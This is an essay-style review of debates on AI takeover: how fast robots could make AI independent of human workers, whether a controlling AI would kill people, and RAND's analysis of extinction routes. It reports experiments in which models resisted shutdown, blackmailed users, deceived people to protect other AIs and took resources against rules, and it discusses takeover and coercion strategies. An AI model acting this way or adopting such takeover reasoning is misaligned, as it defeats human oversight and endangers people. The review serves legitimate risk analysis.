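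Those years all start from full automation, and the economists Jones and Tonetti expect the path there to be slow. In a preliminary paper, they find that automation makes output only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would be if growth had not accelerated. The gains are small because human workers, who improve slowly, still perform some tasks, and these "weak links" hold back everything else. The numbers are rough, since Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how fast automation would spread.

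Binder answers that a few remaining human tasks would not matter much. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is a good argument about growth, but it assumes the workers are alive. An economy that relied on people for 5% of its tasks could double every year and still break down within weeks of their deaths, so rapid growth is weaker evidence of self-sufficiency than it first appears.

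### Haulage, parts and planning

Kaveh, who is mainly criticising *AI 2027*, accepts that a machine could surpass the best humans at almost everything, but disputes that it could then remake the physical world as easily as it hacks a computer. Kaveh argues that to build a machine civilisation, it would have to haul enormous amounts of material around the globe, which takes a long time however good the plan.

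In *AI 2027*, the robot economy buys what it needs from human mines and factories until it is about as large as the human economy, rather than duplicating the world's supply chains overnight. By then, its planners have already prospected for new mines and built huge amounts of mining equipment. Kaveh's objection applies better to the speed of this build-up than to its general course.

Binder's work came out before Kaveh's essay, but it is the closest thing to a quantitative reply. The tables already include mining and freight. Poorer ores would make copper, nickel, lead and zinc two to three times as capital-intensive to extract, but *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* finds that this lowers g by only about 0.02. Oil is a bigger problem, because building an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. Binder estimates that switching to solar power, batteries and nuclear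 plants would make the doubling time closer to two years than one.

But a national table in dollars can't show that a factory is idle because it lacks one part. The model also assumes a planner who always puts capital where it will do the most good, whereas Kaveh emphasises the limits of planning. Advanced chips may be the most serious omission. In the comments on Part 1, one reader argued that chip production might delay everything, however much investors spent. Binder thought this unlikely because chipmaking needs only a small share of the economy's equipment, but acknowledged that the broad categories could hide a shortage.

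In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) looked at how production responded to sudden demand in the past. American output of fighter planes grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and by a factor of 2.8 a year during it. The American synthetic rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing, even with massive government funding. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor rose to between 1.4 and 2.2 times its previous level.

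New robot factories would take six to nine months to build in China with unlimited money, and two years or more in most Western countries. Denain and Rivière suppose that demand for robots surges at the end of 2027. They consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would require unusually good luck. In *AI 2027*, production reaches 12 million robots a year by the end of 2028. The forecasts are not fully comparable, because the robots in *AI 2027* need not be humanoids, and Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people manage the work and leave out robots that build robots. Even so, Denain and Rivière's figures suggest that Kaveh is right to doubt a takeover in 2030 and that the delay may be only a matter of years.

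### Counting the doublings

If the number of robots grows at a steady rate, the time it takes to reach a target is

time = doubling time × log₂(target / start)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings. Going from 100,000 robots to 1 billion, for example, takes 13.3 doublings. That is about 13 years at one doubling a year, or 3.3 years at one every three months. Lee mentions a range of 100 million to 1 billion for a robot workforce.

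The starting figure of 100,000 is too high for humanoids. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. At that pace, about three-quarters of all humanoids built by the end of 2025 would have been built that year, so 16,000 is a reasonable estimate of the number in existence. The last row shows a later start, after production has expanded.

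| Robots at the start | Doublings to 1 billion | One a year | One every six months | One every three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 15.9 | 15.9 years | 8.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 100,000 | 13.3 | 13.3 years | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 10 million | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |

Starting from the real figure instead of the assumed one adds fewer than three doublings. The doubling time matters far more, and there is little reason to expect it to stay at six months. Most of today's humanoids go to research or marketing, and growth is easy when the numbers are tiny. Denain and Rivière also found a shortage of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. A typical humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and current world output would cap production at about 500,000 humanoids a year. Production would reach that limit after five more doublings, or two and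 a half years at the recent pace. Denain and Rivière expect suppliers to raise the limit, perhaps by 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand is high enough.

The formula also leaves out breakdowns. If a billion robots lasted five years each, factories would have to build 200 million a year to keep the number steady. That is 20 times the top of the range Denain and Rivière consider plausible for 2030. But a self-sufficient economy might need far fewer than a billion robots, since many jobs suit excavators, vehicles and fixed arms better than humanoids. Each tenfold cut in the number needed would mean 3.3 fewer doublings.

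### What robots can do now

AI built for other purposes can already control some machines. Binder reports that large language models run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. Other systems learn fine movements from recordings of people operating machines by remote control. These systems can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

These results give some support to Cotra's view that control is the main obstacle and that general methods are overcoming it. They also fit Binder's argument that an AI able to do every remote job could operate a robot too, since remote work already includes spatial reasoning and real-time control. But repairing a power station is much harder than folding laundry, and Denain and Rivière judge that most of today's humanoid robots can't do much useful work.

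The demonstrations also don't show how long a robot can work before it breaks, what the repair costs or whether another robot can do it. A high success rate on single actions can still mean a low success rate on whole jobs. If a repair took 20 steps, each step succeeded 95% of the time and any failure ruined the job, only about 36% of repairs would succeed. A robot that noticed its mistakes and tried again would do much better, so recovering from errors may matter more than succeeding on the first attempt.

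Robots may not need hands as good as ours. Binder notes that amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. Lee is much more sceptical overall but concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. Reliability is harder to work around. Lee once thought that a simple wheeled robot that delivered lunch to students would soon be everywhere. Six years later, the company behind it had grown a great deal, but its robots were still far from everywhere, perhaps partly because they needed too much maintenance.

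### Ways round the missing workers

An AI could gain control well before it could do without people. It could pay workers, threaten them or let them carry on as before. *One Does Not Simply Replace the Humans* argues that keeping people around is probably the best route to almost any goal, because they already provide so much physical infrastructure. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. She thinks that millions of robots and perhaps only thousands of unskilled people might eventually be enough, with the people wearing cameras and earpieces so that the AI could direct them. Lee agrees that such a society could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but thinks that it would still need tens of millions of people.

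An AI that needed tens of millions of workers would have to keep a whole country alive, with farms, clean water, doctors and probably families. Those workers could also strike or sabotage the machines. An AI that needed only a few thousand would be much more dangerous, because it could coerce or recruit them far more easily and let everyone else die without losing its workforce. Neither arrangement would amount to extinction as long as the AI needed the workers.

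A smaller base would also require fewer robots. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a scenario in which an AI takes over one country, builds its robots there and then releases biological weapons. Building 10 million robots instead of a billion would take 6.6 fewer doublings. But the base would need its own version of every essential industry, and few countries make both advanced chips and the machines that produce them.

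After a catastrophe, the robots in such a base could scavenge solar panels, chips and spare parts from empty cities, perhaps keeping it running for years. The base could also switch to older kinds of chips that are easier to make, but it would still have to produce new chips before its existing ones failed. If an AI attacked at this stage, its survival would depend on learning to run an industry it had never run by itself, with no suppliers left to help. How small a base could be and still survive is an open question, and answering it would do more to clarify the risk than another estimate of how fast a whole national economy could double.

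The most radical option is to replace factories with something closer to living things. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing laboratory work until they produce tiny semi-biological machines that copy themselves. *AI 2027* mentions an artificial alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. Such machines would need neither reducers nor a mine in Chile, and their growth would make the earlier table irrelevant. Bacteria copy themselves within hours, so self-copying at that speed is possible, but it doesn't follow that anyone could design bacteria to generate power and make computer chips. Lee expects that enough smart AI would eventually find some such method, though it might take decades. This route is hard to rule out, and its timing is even harder to predict, because it depends on inventions that nobody can yet describe in detail.

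### What would settle it

Cotra wants someone to map every step of AI production and work out how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. Researchers could then track that number from year to year. She expects robots to take over more of these steps in the next few years, and would forecast a longer timeline if general-purpose robotics made no progress. Lee would watch the number of humanoid robots, their price and how easy they are to repair. If specialised robots improved quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would take this as a sign that people were still essential.

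More decisive evidence would be a chain of industrial sites that robots ran for several years without any human entering. The chain would include a mine, a power station, a chip plant and a robot factory, and the robots would repair everything, including one another. All their materials and components would also have to come from sites without human workers, because an automated factory could still depend on people to make its spare parts. If robots managed this, even on a small scale, the objection that machines cannot do without people would fail, and only the speed of expansion would remain in dispute. If AI had been able to do nearly all office work for a decade and companies still could not keep such a chain running, Lee's forecast would look much better than Cotra's.

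Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people still help with some of it, and nobody knows whether the economy could run without human workers.

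## Would an AI in control have reason to kill people?

An AI that could run an economy by itself could survive human extinction, but that alone would give it no reason to cause it. Seeking power and wanting to kill are separate motives, though popular accounts often treat them as one. A government can seize power and keep its subjects alive, and a careless company can kill people without wanting power over anyone. Researchers have done much more work on whether AI systems would seek power than on what those systems would do to people afterwards.

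### Why an AI might seek power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) traces the usual argument to Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. A machine that has to fetch coffee cannot do so after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it doesn't value its own existence. Money, computing power and information would also help it. So would keeping its present goal, because it would not fetch the coffee if someone changed that goal to making tea. Bostrom concluded that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such instrumental goals, whatever they ultimately want. MIRI's general argument depends heavily on this idea.

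Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that this conclusion is too quick, because agents don't always do what would be useful to them. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. For a takeover, the AI would also have to pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control of its future. Very few people want that kind of power, even though nearly everyone wants some money.

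Supporters usually answer that the AI will be misaligned and so lack these scruples. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The standard examples of goals going wrong in training also tend to come from very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to hoard keys instead of using them to open chests. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models understand what people mean, but weaker evidence about how a model would act if it had the power to do such things.

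Tarsney defends part of the original argument. He treats power as the range of results an agent can bring about, and asks what an agent with randomly chosen preferences would do. Such agents often favour the more powerful option, but sometimes nobody can say which option that is. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and can either rule one out, leaving the others at 1/3 each, or raise one to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. If it dreads one outcome and likes the rest equally, it should rule that one out, because this guarantees a good result, while the alternative gives at most a 5/6 chance of one. If it wants only one outcome, it should raise the probability of that one, since 1/2 is better than 1/3.

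*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a similarly limited conclusion by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, that random desires only bias an agent towards certain choices, such as those that leave more choices open later. But Tarsney points out that the uncertainty matters much less when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because such power would let it achieve almost anything it might want. The argument therefore applies best to the fast-takeover view, in which one system could gain control of everything, and is much less predictive in a world of many rival AIs, where a bid for power is risky.

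Tarsney also notes that gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from others. If several friends order a pizza and each would accept any topping the others suggest, each has complete power over the order. Power becomes a contest when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. An AI and humanity might well be in that position, but the AI could win without killing anyone.

### What models do when someone tries to stop them

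In some of the best-known experiments, AI models acted to prevent their own shutdown or that of other AI systems. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave models a simple task and then began to shut them down. Some models interfered with the shutdown up to 97% of the time, despite an explicit instruction not to. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall that models in their experiments a year earlier would blackmail a user to avoid shutdown. The OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and others deceived people to stop them from shutting down other AI systems.

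These results are hard to interpret because small changes in wording can matter a lot. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) note that a follow-up analysis attributed much of the shutdown resistance to ambiguous instructions. They tried to avoid this problem by giving ten models seven realistic office tasks. In one task, an agent had to keep a cloud service running on a tight budget. It could cut usage and ask for more money, or break the rules by taking credits from another team.

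The models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 trials, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models took 57 of them, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. Blocking the permitted route raised the number from 4 in 210 trials to 37 in 210. Telling a model that success was critical made no difference. In versions of the tasks that allowed the shortcut, models used it less when it no longer helped. This supports the idea that models take shortcuts because they are useful, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no evidence of coherent planning against users.

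More recently, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents at work. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models and let each model check whether the request came from its real operator. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on sessions with real software developers. In the developer sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

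Biyani and colleagues also ran the command-line tasks without any way to check a request, and hid fake requests in files that the agents had to read:

| Model | Failed to stop, could check the request | Failed to stop, could not check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
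| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Some apparent resistance is reasonable caution. Fable 5 often ignored requests to stop that it could not check, but it almost never fell for a fake one, and it almost always stopped when it could check. Other refusals look more like a reluctance to leave work unfinished. After being warned that its budget was nearly gone and told to stop, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix".

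ScienceAlert reports that Schlatter's team also suspects a drive to finish the task rather than a will to survive. This is not very reassuring, because Omohundro's argument does not require a will to survive. A system that treats shutdown as an obstacle to its task is doing what he predicted, though on a tiny scale. But *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the case for catastrophic shutdown resistance needs much more evidence. Finishing a software fix against orders is very different from trying to rule the world, though the agents that acquired resources against instructions in the summer of 2026 came somewhat closer.

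### Threats, resources and side effects

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares assumes an AI that is completely indifferent to people and argues that it would kill them because they might threaten it and because it could use the resources that keep them alive. Paul Christiano, replying in the comments, gives more weight to damage from rapid industrial growth.

The threat from people is greatest during the takeover, when they can still bomb data centres or cut off the power. Christiano thinks killing most people might be the easiest way for a fairly weak AI to win. Soares adds that survivors could build a rival superintelligence, and that killing them would be easier than watching them all. The researcher Carl Shulman replies that an advanced AI society would have the resources to assign several superintelligent guards to every person. If so, the threat is a weak reason for a very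 powerful AI to kill anyone.

But an AI weak enough for people to threaten probably still needs their labour. So that threat is a good reason to kill everyone only after machines can replace human workers and before the AI is safe from attack. This period could be short, or it might never come if the AI becomes secure first.

The need for resources is greatest somewhat later, when machines have filled the easily available land but most of their industry is still on Earth. *AI 2027* places the killing at about this point. People would be poor fuel. Soares recalls, without having checked the figure recently, that burning all the living matter on a square metre of land yields about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers there in a day. An AI would gain that energy only once, whereas it could use the land for solar panels or factories indefinitely. Much later, an AI might surround the Sun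 with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) and leave Earth to freeze.

Growth could also kill people as a side effect, for example through waste heat. People now use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. Ten doublings, which would take a decade at one doubling a year, would raise this to about 2 × 10¹⁶ watts, nearly all of which would end up as heat. If the energy came from nuclear fuel or from collectors in space, the added heat would equal about an eighth of the sunlight that reaches Earth, enough to warm the surface by roughly 10°C. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because the ground would absorb most of the sunlight that hits them anyway.

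This danger is greatest while industry is growing fast on Earth, especially if several AIs are competing. A single AI in secure control would lose little by slowing down. But in a war between AIs, a lead of a few days in growth might decide who wins, so neither side could safely stop to protect farmland. Christiano considers such a conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

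### What it would cost to leave Earth alone

Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of the Sun's total output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. The fraction is

1.7 × 10¹⁷ / 3.8 × 10²⁶ ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that had surrounded the Sun with collectors could leave a gap for Earth and barely notice the loss. But an AI that had only just taken over would have no such collectors, and its mines, factories and launch sites would all be on Earth. The cost of sparing the planet therefore depends on how far the AI has expanded:

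| Sunlight within the AI's reach | Share lost by leaving Earth its sunlight |
|---|---|
| Only what reaches Earth | All of it |
| Twice as much | Half |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.1% |
| 1 million times as much | One part in a million |
| The Sun's whole output | About one part in 2.2 billion |

Getting from the first row to the last would take about 31 doublings. Sparing the whole planet would take the largest share of the AI's resources during the early doublings, so people would have to survive those to benefit from the small share needed at the end.

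An AI could also keep people alive without preserving the planet. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), imagines an AI that boils the oceans and destroys the biosphere but keeps people in a shelter. Keeping people alive this way would take fairly few resources, even at an early stage. Eight billion human bodies use about 8 × 10¹¹ watts. Even if crops turned only 1% of sunlight into food, feeding everyone would take about 1/2,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

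Greenblatt and Christiano think an AI would mainly lose time by keeping people alive. Greenblatt thinks the delay to industrial expansion would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year. For an AI that plans to spread through the galaxies, he estimates the loss at well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Christiano estimates it at between a billionth and a trillionth.

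These figures assume a patient AI. If it valued everything 5% less for each year of delay, waiting a month would reduce the value by about 0.4%, which is roughly four million times a billionth. Greenblatt notes that impatience would also make a long struggle for power less attractive and a deal with people more attractive. A billionth of the reachable universe could still be a whole galaxy, and an AI that valued every additional star equally might refuse to give that up for people it cared about only slightly.

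### Reasons to spare people

If an AI places no value on people at all, it won't spare them just because doing so would take few of its resources. Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence to let Earth keep its sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. Readers objected that Arnault has given large sums to charity. But he gives to causes he has chosen, so the comparison still refutes the idea that people will be safe simply because the solar system is large, though it leaves open whether an AI would care about people a little.

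Christiano thinks an AI in control might well choose to keep people alive. People spend money on many things they care about only slightly, such as preserving nature, and a trillionth of the world's income is only about $100 a year. He expects an AI's preferences to be similarly messy. They could include some concern for the civilisation that built it, but also some dislike of people.

Soares replies that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it fully. He accepts that an AI is moderately likely to care about something close to humans, but he expects it to replace real people with an improved imitation, which he counts as killing them. Soares is right that slight concern could take a form nobody would want, but his essay doesn't show that nearly all such concern would end that way. He says the essay was meant only to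 explain what a completely indifferent AI would do.

An AI might also spare people out of caution about other powerful agents. It might meet aliens who care about humanity, or other AIs that would distrust a system known to have killed its makers, or it might suspect that it is in a simulation testing its behaviour. Christiano and Greenblatt take these possibilities seriously because sparing people would take so few resources that a very small incentive could be enough. Soares grants that an AI might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. Nobody has evidence about what aliens want, so these ideas make it harder to be certain of extinction but give little reason to expect survival.

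Trade is a more practical reason to spare people, and it could matter before any takeover. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law pushes people and capable AIs towards conflict. A company owns its AI and can replace a system that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%. An AI that expects this has reason to resist, and its resistance gives people a stronger reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace.

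"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A promise between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. But courts could enforce small deals, such as computing time in return for a cancer treatment. Billions of these deals might make peace worth more to both sides than winning a conflict, and an AI with property would have something to lose if it broke the law.

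A simplified version of the reasoning is that peace pays when

T / r > G

where T is the yearly gain from trade, r is the rate at which the AI discounts the future, and G is what it would gain from a successful attack, after subtracting the costs and risks. If r is 5% and trade is worth 10 units a year, peace is worth 200 units and beats an attack worth 150. If better machines reduce the value of trade to 5 units a year, peace is worth only 100 and the attack wins.

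Salib and Goldstein expect human work to remain valuable for longer than many people think, because of comparative advantage. Yudkowsky objects that comparative advantage assumes both sides survive and keep their property. Cars made many horses worth less than their feed, and European settlers often gained more by taking Native American land than by trading with its owners. Trade would therefore protect people best while they can still defend themselves and have something to sell. An AI that had already taken over could ignore the courts. On the slow-displacement view, Salib and Goldstein's proposal could also harm people, because AIs that own property could outbid them for land and energy.

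### How many people would die after a takeover

Greenblatt combines these considerations into a rough estimate. If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of all people to die on average and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. He counts it as death if an AI changes someone beyond recognition without their consent.

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | About 30% of people on average | 15% |
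| An active wish to kill or alter people | An 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people on average, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5%, on the same condition |
| All causes | About 50% of people on average | About 25% |

The estimate for industrial expansion depends mostly on whether AIs would care slightly about keeping people alive. Greenblatt puts the chance of this at 85% and guesses that such concern would be enough in 80% of those cases. Multiplying the two gives a 68% chance that slight concern protects people. He then adjusts for AIs that care more or don't want to expand quickly. One reader put the chance of slight concern at no more than 10–15%, and neither this estimate nor Greenblatt's rests on much evidence. Using 15% instead of 85% lowers the chance of protection from 68% to 12%.

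In an earlier comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and he later lowered this to perhaps 20%. In another response to his notes, the expected death toll after a takeover is about 89% of people, partly because an AI might behave erratically instead of calculating what it would give up to spare them.

MIRI thinks takeover almost always means extinction, because it expects the AI to have no lasting concern for living people. Christiano puts the chance that a takeover kills billions at about 50%. Supporters of the slow-displacement view think it matters less whether the AI wants to kill people, since people could starve in an economy that had stopped serving them. Thorstad does not think the usual arguments show that AI would seek power on that scale in the first place.

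If Christiano and Greenblatt are right about when killing is useful, a takeover by an AI that can barely defeat humanity could kill more people than one by an AI so powerful that people pose no threat to it.

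## Could an AI kill nearly everyone?

Even an AI with a reason to kill everyone might fail, because people live almost everywhere and adapt to very different conditions. The most direct study of whether it could succeed is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published at RAND in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, writes in his Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that when he proposed the project, pandemics and nuclear war seemed more real to him than AI doom.

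The team assumed that an AI would try to kill everyone, then asked whether it could do so through nuclear war, disease or deliberate heating of the climate. They counted only the death of the whole species as extinction. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. One convincing scenario would have refuted it.

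Vermeer and his colleagues chose this approach partly because they doubted that forecasts help governments much. Forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10%, which gives officials little idea of what to guard against. Detailed scenarios are also scarce. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that work on a sudden loss of control tends to focus on preventing or aligning superintelligence and says less about what would follow. Its own diagram has only three boxes, leading from superintelligence to biological weapons and drones to extinction. The RAND study is mostly about the step from the second box to the third.

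### Nuclear war, disease and a hotter planet

The report's conclusions about the three routes differ considerably, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes them.

| Route | Main obstacle | RAND's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Too few warheads to reach everyone or ruin all farmland | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Disease | Communities that isolate themselves | Undetermined, but not ruled out |
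| Heating the planet | Very large production that has to stay hidden | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear |

For nuclear war, the team supposed that an AI could launch all of the roughly 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold. People are too scattered for the explosions to hit everyone, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. Even if the AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. That comparison is only a rough guide, since nobody knows how much ash it would take to wipe out humans. But it isn't clear that even an impact of that size would kill everyone today. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a Cambridge review of the research, says only that some past cataclysms "might have" wiped out humans if they had happened now.

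The verdict is about the effects of a nuclear war, and the team was much less reassuring about whether AI could start one. A government might give AI a part in launch decisions, or an AI might deceive leaders with propaganda or false technical data, or gain unauthorised control of the weapons. The report treats deception and unauthorised control as serious risks, according to *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers. The verdict also assumes today's arsenals, and a world with a million warheads would need a new analysis. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if AI made the world's industry many times larger, nuclear stockpiles could grow by a similar factor.

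Vermeer's team found disease harder to judge and could not determine whether the scenario presents a likely extinction risk. The team thinks that engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone they infected, and that an AI could help them reach the whole world quickly. But some communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, and the AI would then have to infect them or kill them in some other way. By then the people who run power stations and data centres would be dying too, and the team expects that the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". Vermeer's article makes a slightly stronger claim, calling pandemics "a plausible extinction threat".

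Heating the planet came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, since survivors could move, to the poles if necessary. But industry can make much more powerful greenhouse gases, some of which last for centuries. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would leave no habitable place on Earth. The report calls this a "potential falsification" of its hypothesis but adds that it's unclear what AI would contribute, since people could do this without it.

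This would be very hard to keep secret. Making 300 million tonnes over 30 years would mean making 10 million tonnes a year. In 2018, atmospheric scientists noticed emissions of roughly 10,000 tonnes a year of a banned ozone-destroying gas, and later traced much of it to eastern China. An industry a thousand times larger would need so many factories and so much raw material and power that many people would notice. The threat is therefore physically possible but difficult to carry out for anyone who still has to hide from governments.

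### What an AI would need in every case

Vermeer's team found that an AI would need the same four things whichever route it took:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and fail to notice what it is doing;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

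The team concluded that the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of these four capabilities. Governments can therefore treat each capability as a warning sign, and progress on one matters more if AI already has the others. Vermeer adds that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, though someone might build an AI with all four capabilities without meaning to.

The barrier to physical action has weakened since the study came out. Sella Nevo of RAND says in its *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) that AI models "couldn't really do much" when the institute began testing them three years earlier. Now they can take some worrying laboratory projects from design to product without humans, and they are getting closer to making pathogens by themselves. This matters more for terrorism and accidents than for extinction, because making a pathogen was never the hardest part of RAND's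 disease scenario. An AI would still have to find and kill the people who had isolated themselves while keeping its own machines running.

The team advised reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, improving the monitoring of pandemics and investing in AI safety research. These measures would help whether or not an AI was behind the attack. Vermeer rejects a halt to AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. This is a judgement about how to weigh benefits against risks, so someone could accept every verdict in the table on the three routes and still want a halt.

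### The difference between most and all

Extinction is much harder to bring about than the largest disaster in history. With 8.2 billion people alive, even extreme death rates leave many survivors:

| Share of people who die | Survivors | Roughly comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million | The world's population in the mid-18th century |
| 99% | 82 million | Germany |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million | London |
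| 99.99% | 820,000 | A medium-sized city |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 | A small town |

Each additional nine cuts the number of survivors by a factor of ten, and it is probably harder to achieve than the one before, because the people still alive are increasingly those whom the attack was least able to reach. A simple formula separates the two ways in which an attack can fall short:

survivors = N × (1 − r × m)

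N is the starting population, r is the share of people the attack reaches, and m is the share of those people who die. A disease that missed one person in a thousand would leave 8.2 million survivors even if it killed everyone it infected. To leave 8,200 people alive, an attack would have to miss or spare no more than one person in a million. This is why RAND's team could accept that a disease might kill almost everyone it infected and still doubt that it would cause human extinction.

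Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each transition between stages on the path to extinction needs its own evidence. Something dangerous has to happen, have real effects, spread widely, defeat attempts to stop it and become a catastrophe for civilisation, and then survival or recovery has to fail. Proof that AI could cause terrible harm does not prove the later stages. The analysis is conceptual, gives no probabilities and tests no scenario in detail, so it is more useful for finding gaps in an argument than for deciding how likely extinction is. In popular accounts, the gap it exposes most often is between catastrophe and the failure of recovery.

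RAND's doubts about that step are very little reassurance about the earlier ones. An attack that killed 90% of humanity, or 7.4 billion people, would count as a failure by the study's standard. Vermeer calls an AI-initiated nuclear war "cataclysmic" even though he expects some people to survive it. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than five billion people could die after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, mostly because soot would block sunlight and harvests would fail. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a single release of an engineered pathogen could kill most people on Earth unless the world had prepared very substantial defences.

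Killing most people would also require fewer of the four capabilities. A false alarm could start a nuclear war without anyone intending to cause extinction. A terrorist group that used AI to make a weapon would not need the AI to keep running afterwards. The RAND report describes it as plausible that "a variety of human actors" could carry out an attack with a new pathogen in the future. Machines that run without people would be needed almost entirely for finding the last survivors.

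Someone living in a large city would probably die in many of the scenarios that RAND counts as survivable for humanity. Readers who remember only that extinction would be very hard to cause may therefore overestimate their own chances of surviving.

### How few people could recover

A minimum viable population is the smallest group likely to last for many generations. Conservation biologists use a rule of thumb that a species needs about 50 breeding individuals to avoid severe inbreeding in the short term, and about 500 to keep enough genetic variety in the long term. The actual population has to be several times larger, because some individuals have no offspring and others have many. For humans, the minimum is therefore probably a few thousand people, which is also Vermeer's figure. He notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, far above that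 level.

If survivors were left in peace, they could rebuild their numbers. A group of 5,000 that grew by 1% a year would reach a million in about 530 years and the present world population in about 1,400. Growth was slower than this for most of human history, so recovery could take much longer. It might also fail if a drought or an outbreak of disease struck early.

The same number of survivors could be distributed in very different ways. Suppose a disease spared one person in 10,000 at random. A city of 10 million would have 1,000 survivors, who could probably find one another. A town of 20,000 would have two, and most villages would have nobody. Worldwide, 820,000 people would survive, but many would be alone, grieving and without the skills to farm. If the 820,000 survivors instead lived in remote communities that the disease had never reached, they would still have their families, tools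 and local knowledge.

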